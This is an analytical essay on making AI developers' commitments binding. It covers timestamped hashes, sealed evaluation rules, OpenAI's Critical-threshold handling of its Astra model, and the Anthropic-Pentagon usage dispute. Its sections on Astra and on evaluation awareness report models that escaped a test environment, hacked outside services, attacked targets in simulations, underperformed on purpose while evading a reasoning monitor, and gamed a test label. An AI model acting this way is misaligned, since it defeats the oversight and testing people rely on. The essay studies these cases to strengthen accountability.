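Publishing a hash can also prove when a document existed. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed merging many customers' hashes into one value, using a structure called a Merkle tree, and printing that value in a newspaper every day. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. The paper also explains that to prove a document existed before some moment, its author has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe.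 Proving that it was created after some moment requires including something nobody could have predicted. For instance, a test report that quotes Tuesday's closing share prices must have been finished after the market closed that day.

A register run by the AI developer Anthropic shows why outside timestamps are useful. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find security flaws in widely used software. Publishing the details before a flaw is fixed would help attackers, so it publishes a hash of each finding and reveals the details later. The register had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each has a "Date committed", but Anthropic (2026) explains that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date on which it computed or first listed the hash. Someone who saved the page on 2 November can show that an entry existed by then, but must trust Anthropic for any earlier date. A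 timestamp from an independent service on each hash would have made that trust unnecessary.

If a hash function breaks, every timestamp that relies on it becomes doubtful, including the old ones. To prevent this, a stronger service has to stamp the evidence again before the function breaks. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by having the new stamp cover the document and the certificate together, since otherwise someone who can produce collisions could substitute another document.

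In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public, but supported a faster move to the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, which replace older methods for signatures and key exchange. A company whose timestamps rely on an older signature scheme therefore has good reason to renew them soon, though the order of entries in a linked chain does not depend on signatures.

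A hash with a sound outside timestamp proves that a text existed by a given date and that nobody has altered it since. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the document "existed in exactly its current form at the time asserted". A January timestamp does not show that a company wrote its plan in January, since the plan could have been written a year earlier.

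### Ways around a sealed rule

Suppose the company seals five plans in January, which limit the share of life-threatening calls the system may miss to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. In June the new version misses 2.2% of them. The company opens the 3% plan, points to its valid timestamp and does not disclose the other four. The 3% limit never constrained the company, because it had a plan to fit any miss rate up to 5%.

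A public register exposes this trick if it lists every commitment and what became of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out such rules. Anthropic never removes a hash, and if it edits a finding's details, the new version gets its own hash and entry while the old one stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. Outsiders can therefore count the commitments, but they cannot read them all, because an entry withdrawn before Anthropic reveals it shows only a hash and a date. A register also misses commitments that the company makes elsewhere. The ambulance service can address this by agreeing with the company in advance that only one entry per version counts and that it must be in a particular register.

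Alternatively, the company might seal a single plan and never open it. It could release the failing version without mentioning the plan, or say that it has lost the random string. A public deadline for opening the plan makes that silence obvious. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) published hashes of flaws that an Anthropic model had found and promised to open each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. An outsider cannot tell from the hash when those 135 days began, so a calendar date would be easier to enforce.

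Missing the deadline for revealing the text must also carry a penalty at least as large as the penalty for whatever the text would prove. Otherwise, a company that would lose a $34 million deposit by revealing its plan could stay silent and pay a $5 million fine instead.

The company could also leave the file and the random string with a notary, who would check them against the published hash on receipt and release them in June. Timelock encryption removes the need for a notary. A group of independent organisations publishes a new value at regular intervals, and the company encrypts its plan so that the value due on a chosen date will unlock it. However, nobody can check before that date that the company encrypted the right file.

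Opening a sealed plan on time achieves little if its rule is vague. A plan might promise to hold back any version that "misses too many serious calls". When it is opened, the hash matches, but the company can still argue that missing 2.2% is not too many. An outsider, such as the hospital doctor who signs off releases, could help by reading the plan in confidence before the company seals it. The company could also publish everything except the numerical limit, or seal the program that calculates the miss rate together with the doctors' judgements, which would leave less wording to dispute.

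The text can also be false. If the plan stated that three doctors judged every call when only one did, its hash would still be valid. Anthropic noted in a footnote that its own April hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Someone independent has to check whether a sealed statement is true. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings for Anthropic and confirmed 6,009 of them. A hash of any of the other 367 would still have matched its file.

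A commitment can be accurate and still fail because it was made too late. Luck and colleagues studied audits in which a developer commits to a model and then proves, without revealing it, that it passes a test. In one of their attacks, a developer who knew the test data in advance built a model that scored over 99% on that data and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The commitment worked as designed, since the developer never swapped the model, but the developer already knew the test data when making it. The remedy is to choose the test data after the developer commits. For example, the dispatch company could seal its software on Monday and use Tuesday's lottery numbers to pick the test calls from a large archive that its engineers have never seen.

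Finally, the company may make a sound commitment and then break it. It seals one plan with a clear 2% limit and opens it on time, but by then it has already released the version that missed 2.2%. Every cryptographic check succeeds, and outsiders can prove that the company broke its own rule rather than argue about what the rule was. But the failing version is already ranking calls, and preventing its release would have taken a separate device, such as the signature check on the dispatchers' screens.

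### Two meanings of "binding"

Cryptographers call a commitment binding if the committer cannot feasibly open it to a different text. Lawyers call a contract binding if a court will enforce it, and economists call a promise binding if the person who made it cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so. The legal and economic senses concern what someone does, whereas a cryptographic commitment only fixes a text.

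Either kind of binding can exist without the other. The sealed 2% limit is binding in the cryptographic sense even if the company can release whatever it likes. A $34 million deposit can restrain the company without any cryptography, but the parties may end up in court over which draft of the test plan they agreed to.

The company can combine the two by writing the hash into the deposit agreement. The agreement could require the company to reveal the plan by 30 June, and instruct the bank to pay the charities if the company misses that date or releases a version that fails the sealed test. The company could no longer dispute the plan's wording, and breaking the rule would cost it money. The bank would still need a trustworthy source for the test result, which a hash of the plan cannot provide.

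## Fixing the evaluation rule before the results are in

The bank holding the dispatch company's deposit has to know what counts as a failed test, and only the sealed plan can settle that. Even a genuine, correctly dated and clearly worded plan can let the company pick its test in June, after it has seen several sets of results.

### If-then commitments

Many of the evaluation rules that frontier developers publish follow a pattern called the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y, and must delay release or further development until they are in place. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The first companies published policies of this kind in late 2023.

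Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He sets a "tripwire" at the point where the model would give a malicious person with a college education, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. This person has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

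People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because someone who expects it decades from now gives up little beyond the cost of running the tests. Karnofsky did not think voluntary promises would stop companies from chasing large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to follow. He also doubted that testers could ever fully rule out a tripwire capability, so he suggested a buffer that applies the safeguards as soon as tests suggest the capability is near.

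The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its makers. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, and concludes that companies should pause. But anyone who writes the 2020 rule today already knows which triggers models have met, so the exercise is weak evidence about what people would have agreed to in 2020.

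### Seven things to fix

A complete evaluation rule fixes seven things. If it leaves any of them open, the company can release a bad version without breaking its commitment.

| Part of the rule | The dispatch company's version | What the company can do if the rule omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact software file, identified by its hash | Test a slow, careful version and ship a faster one |
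| Test | The 5,000 recorded calls, with the doctors' grades | Switch to easier calls |
| Effort | Bad phone lines, strong accents and the server load of a busy night | Test clear recordings on idle servers |
| Threshold | At most ten misses among the 500 life-threatening calls | Argue that eleven is close enough |
| Consequence | The version stays off dispatchers' screens until it passes on fresh calls | Release it with a warning |
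| Judge | A hospital doctor whom the company cannot dismiss | Let its own engineers decide which misses count |
| Deadline | A published result before any release | Release in June and test in October |

Running the test inside secure hardware can help prove which version the company tested. The other parts depend on careful drafting. OpenAI faced a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, partly because people read the conditions in its rule differently.

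The effort testers put in matters even more for frontier models, because they are trying to find the most a model can do. A model that seems harmless may prove dangerous with a better prompt, extra training or more tools. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the model's highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

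The scoring method can also decide the result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, and a score of 80% suggests that a model may have reached the "High" level of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with the model, gives Astra's score as 63%. But Astra had declined to answer some questions fully, and counting those as correct, because it may have known the answers, raises the score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher score, as it had for earlier models. A developer that had not fixed its scoring method in advance could have used the lower score and reported that the model was below the threshold.

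### What a late choice is worth

Suppose the company can score a new version in five ways and choose which one counts after seeing the results. Suppose also that the version is bad, that it would wrongly pass each metric 5% of the time, and that the five results are independent. The chance that it fails all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so it passes at least one about 23% of the time. If a release is worth $10 million, choosing the metric afterwards raises the company's expected gain from $500,000 to about $2.3 million. With twenty metrics, the bad version passes at least one 64% of the time.

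Real metrics usually overlap. Five scores calculated from the same calls tend to rise and fall together, which brings the figure below 23%, though never below 5%.

Repeated testing has the same effect. A version that truly misses 3% of life-threatening calls has about an 11% chance of passing the company's test, which allows up to ten misses out of 500. If the company can retest it on fresh sets of calls until it passes, that chance rises to about 46% over five attempts. The rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require the company to pool the results.

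The company could instead promise to pass all five metrics. Under the same assumptions, a bad version would then pass about once in three million tries. But a good version that fails each metric 5% of the time would fail at least one 23% of the time, and the company would soon want exceptions. Medical researchers usually name one main result in advance, called the primary outcome, and treat the rest as secondary.

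### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. All were supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers record the outcomes they plan to measure, opened in 2000.

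The fall is large, but this is only a before-and-after comparison, and medicine changed in other ways over those decades. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, for example, so a new drug had less to add. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether each trial had an industry sponsor and whether it used a placebo, but checks like these cannot rule out every other explanation.

In psychology, researchers have compared papers from the same period. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to accept the paper before the researchers collect any data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard papers and found that the results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* cites these figures alongside two similar comparisons that also included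 ordinary preregistration, where researchers file a plan but the journal makes no commitment. Those comparisons found smaller gaps (79% against 64%, and 66% against 48%).

The larger gap for registered reports makes sense because they bind the journal as well as the researchers. Journals strongly prefer positive results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. Researchers might also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would exaggerate the gap. Poor quality is a less likely explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on 19 criteria, and the standard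 papers did not score higher on any.

Registration alone does not make people follow the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial in five leading medical journals over several months, comparing each paper with the plan its authors had filed earlier. All five journals had endorsed guidelines on correct reporting. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that in 67 trials, the authors left out 354 planned outcomes and silently added 357 new ones.

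The team wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from the researchers who had run the trials, some of whom thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after the trial had started. The registered plans made the changes easy to prove, but readers learned of them only because outsiders checked. The dispatch company's plan needs somebody whose job is to compare the June result with the January text.

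### OpenAI's Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply one of its own rules to a model it wanted to release. Under its 2025 framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

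Some of the seven parts are firmer than others. The framework gives detailed instructions on effort, and OpenAI sets scores for its automated tests in advance. But those scores only inform a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the threshold, and nobody has defined how many systems count as "many". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The halt clause does not list the activities that must stop or require anyone outside OpenAI to approve the new standard. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, although it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

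In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Astra, which was still in development, was not involved. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, then let work resume as it became safer. It also paused some training for two weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

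On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused only the activities on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

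OpenAI's posts make it possible to assign most of these measures to a cause.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate limits on frontier models running code or using the internet in research clusters | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | Critical threshold |
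| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools, beyond training and tests | Critical threshold |
| Delay to the release while OpenAI strengthened protections against misuse | Critical threshold |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Unclear |

The two-week pause attracted the most attention, but it is poor evidence that the threshold worked. OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. According to Forlini, the company also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". However, the September post describes the pause as a response to the incident, and the timing fits, since staff were already discussing a slowdown before the Astra finding.

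There is still a good case that the rule held. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the capability, as Karnofsky's buffer would require, and announced the finding within a day. The stricter controls delayed research, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI could also have argued for a lower rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections and took control of a hardened operating system without expert guidance.

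The case against is that OpenAI judged its own compliance throughout. Between 7 August and 1 September, it could say the halt clause did not strictly apply because Astra was not yet confirmed as Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had put new safeguards in place and could say the clause no longer required a halt. Outsiders therefore cannot point to a day on which OpenAI clearly had to stop all development. The large run restarted four days before the public learned that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after reading an internal report, and the public saw only a summary of that report.

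OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. When OpenAI held back a later model that September, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone.

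The threshold seems to have changed what OpenAI did with Astra. The episode doesn't show whether it would have stopped leaders determined to carry on, because OpenAI was already slowing down for other reasons. A stricter clause would have been easier to check. For instance, OpenAI could have promised that once it could not rule out the Critical level, it would start no training run above a stated size until an outside evaluator confirmed that it met a published standard.

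### Tests that go stale

If a rule fixes a test for years, the test can stop measuring anything useful. ExploitBench, one of the public tests OpenAI used for Astra, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

The OpenAI system card gives a reason to distrust that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but took control using a different published flaw that it recalled. Its training data had probably covered some of the same history as the test. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

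Other tests failed for more mundane reasons. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because models had become too good at them for the scores to show a difference. It retired a biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

Replacing a stale test is sensible, but outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from choosing a convenient one. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level in the same document that reported Astra's results on them. Astra scored below the threshold on all three. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the thresholds and had begun work on replacement tests before it tested Astra, so there is no particular reason to suspect it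 of fitting the thresholds to the results. But readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the order of events. A hash of the tests and thresholds, with an outside timestamp from before testing began, would have removed that doubt without revealing the questions.

The dispatch company faces a similar problem when callers start using video or a new disease changes what an emergency sounds like. It can set the procedure for replacing its test in January, even though it cannot yet write the new test. The plan might let the hospital doctor replace up to a fifth of the test calls each year, and require the company to run both the old and new tests on the current version and the next one. If the new test is easier, the current version will score higher on it than on the old one.

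### Tests that models recognise

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often do this, and they built a tool to measure how easily models recognise a given test. The ability extends beyond the most advanced systems. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models from seven families. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a passing score gives the judge little evidence of how it will behave in use.

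*SayDo* (2026) measured how safely models act when they control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. Two other open models showed a gap in the same direction. The suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour, since tasks that look like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but it poured a chemical anyway.

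Experiments that directly change the model's awareness give better evidence of cause. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes such experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test.

Apollo also spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. At one level of reasoning effort, Astra's outputs expressed suspicion of a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 51%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

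A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute noted that if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked that out, the runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

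A capability threshold can also fail because a model could score badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it hides its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance if Astra attempted it. This matters most where Astra scored below a threshold, as on the Critical biology tests.

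The evaluation rule can specify in advance what happens when a model recognises that it is being tested. It might void any test in which the model voices that suspicion in more than 10% of runs, and count a void test as a failure. Under that rule, Apollo's test of Astra would have been void, and OpenAI would have needed a more realistic one before release. The rule would also give developers a reason to train models not to voice suspicion, so it would have to forbid such training and give the judge enough access to check for it.

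## Fixing what the system may be used for

The company's promise never to use the system to refuse anyone an ambulance is much harder to check than its evaluation rule. The evaluation rule covers only the company's own releases, perhaps four a year, and the hospital doctor who checks the June test result has to look at one software version and one score. Checking the promise means looking at every emergency call. If the ambulance service takes 1,000 calls a day and one in 5,000 ends in a refusal, there will be 73 breaches a year among 365,000 calls, most of them committed by the service's dispatchers, who never made the promise.

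Whether a use is allowed also depends on its purpose, which the company can rarely tell from the software. A dispatcher may use a low urgency score to decide who gets the next ambulance, but a manager who uses the same score to decide who gets none breaks the rule. The company can see every score on its servers, but it has no staff in the control room where the service decides whether to send an ambulance.

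### Four ways to carry a use rule

The company and the service first have to agree on what "refuse" means. They might count a call as refused if no ambulance goes out and the only recorded reason is the system's score, or if the call waits an hour without a dispatcher reviewing it. They can then put the rule in a public pledge, a usage policy (the terms a developer sets for everyone who uses its product), a negotiated contract, or a technical block that makes the forbidden act fail.

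| Carrier | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The developer alone | Anyone who happens to find out, often an employee or journalist | Criticism |
| Usage policy | Usually the developer alone | The developer, if it can see how customers use the product | The developer may suspend the customer |
| Contract | Both parties together | Either party, if the contract gives it access to records | Damages or termination, if the injured party wants them |
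| Technical block | Whoever controls the software | Whoever reads the software's records | The act fails, if the software recognises it |

The company can easily post or delete a pledge on its website. Such a pledge also binds the wrong organisation, since the ambulance service has promised nothing.

A usage policy does apply to the service, which accepts it as a condition of using the software. But the company's main sanction is to end the service's access. Switching off the rankings on a busy Saturday night could hurt more callers than the breach did, so the service has little reason to believe the company would do it.

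With a contract, the company can no longer change the rule alone, and the service can agree to hand over records showing which callers got an ambulance. To stop the company and the service from waiving the rule together, the contract could give a patients' charity the right to enforce it and to veto changes. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce contract terms written for their benefit.

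As a technical block, the company could leave out any command that lets the software close a call, so that every call stays on the screen until a dispatcher acts. But a low-ranked call could still stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely if twelve ambulances become free each hour and twelve more urgent calls arrive each hour. The company can prevent this by moving any call to the top after 45 minutes. It would be harder to stop the service from writing a short script that reads the scores and closes every call below a cut-off. Secure chips can help show that the approved software is running, but not what people do with its output.

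Blocks are also clumsy. If eighty people report the same motorway crash, a dispatcher has to close seventy-nine calls by hand. The company would probably do best to use a block for what the software does itself and a contract for what people do with the scores, with the charity entitled to compare the calls with the ambulance records.

### The terms Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disputed a use rule that was backed by a contract but not enforced by a technical block. The fullest account of the facts comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

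US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can pick and strike a target without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin called this policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

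In autumn 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the second threat would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the first treated it as a danger.

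Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designations, dated 3 March, were narrower and covered government procurement.

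### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's case rests first on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can review what officials do. If a supplier's executives, whom voters cannot remove, can forbid a use that the law allows, they take a public decision away from the officials accountable for it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

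Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they wanted an exception to its restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but a commander might reasonably not want to depend on getting that answer. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

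The government's remaining concern was the model itself, because Anthropic trains values into Claude and officials cannot tell by inspecting a model how those values will affect a mission. In 2025, a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing each model before deployment helps, but the Pentagon also has to plan around models it has not yet seen. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas raised this at a hearing in May, telling Anthropic's lawyer that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

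Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its models fail. On surveillance, it thought legality was too weak a standard, because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law would allow any use Congress had not yet prohibited. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

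The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, but a weaker reason to punish the company for offering them. If a supplier won't sell its product for a particular use, the government can still buy elsewhere or ask Congress for new powers. Anthropic's lawyer similarly said that the government could simply not buy the model (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The government can answer that contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so it would still depend on Claude after ending its own purchases. That justifies keeping Claude out of those products, but not Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

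### Two courts, two results

Hegseth made two designations under separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. It challenged the designation under Section 3252 of Title 10 in the California court. Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 of Title 41 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed the second case there.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
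|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocks the Section 3252 designation and the enforcement of Trump's and Hegseth's posts |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's site, describes the March ruling. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

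By August, the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin found that the government's only remaining reason was distrust, which came largely from Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had failed to give it a hearing before acting. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

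The D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about speech. Writing for the majority, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, on occasions when those restrictions had stopped government tasks, and on the dispute over the military operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" in May, dissented.

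Differences in the statutes' wording may explain part of the split. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, and the wording does not explain that disagreement.

The September decision makes technical restrictions riskier for developers, at least when the customer is the Pentagon, because the majority treated such restrictions as evidence for the designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision also leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

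Either case may not be over. Axios expected the government to appeal the August ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and in late November Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Section 4713 designation still stands. The Pentagon did not wait for the judges, and by 11 September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

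### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI nevertheless listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

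OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls to enforce those limits. It provides its models only through the cloud, so they do not run on devices in the field such as drones. It also runs its own safety software, including classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden requests. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, contrasts this approach with that of labs that relied mainly on usage policies.

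This arrangement should let OpenAI detect some breaches that Anthropic could not. But classifiers work from requests, and a request to match names with phone locations looks much the same in a lawful criminal inquiry as in mass surveillance. A model kept in the cloud can also still send instructions to a weapon over a network. The Decoder saw "plenty of wiggle room" in the phrase about lawful use, and Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff. If the Pentagon's lawyers approve a use that OpenAI's classifiers block, the two sides will have to settle whether the clause overrides the classifier.

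DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

Anthropic's restrictions therefore stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for two purposes, but did little to stop it from using another company's model for them. Nothing outside Anthropic forced the company to keep the restrictions, since the Pentagon wanted them gone and the people whom the military might watch or target had no say. The restrictions survived because Anthropic chose to accept the consequences of keeping them.

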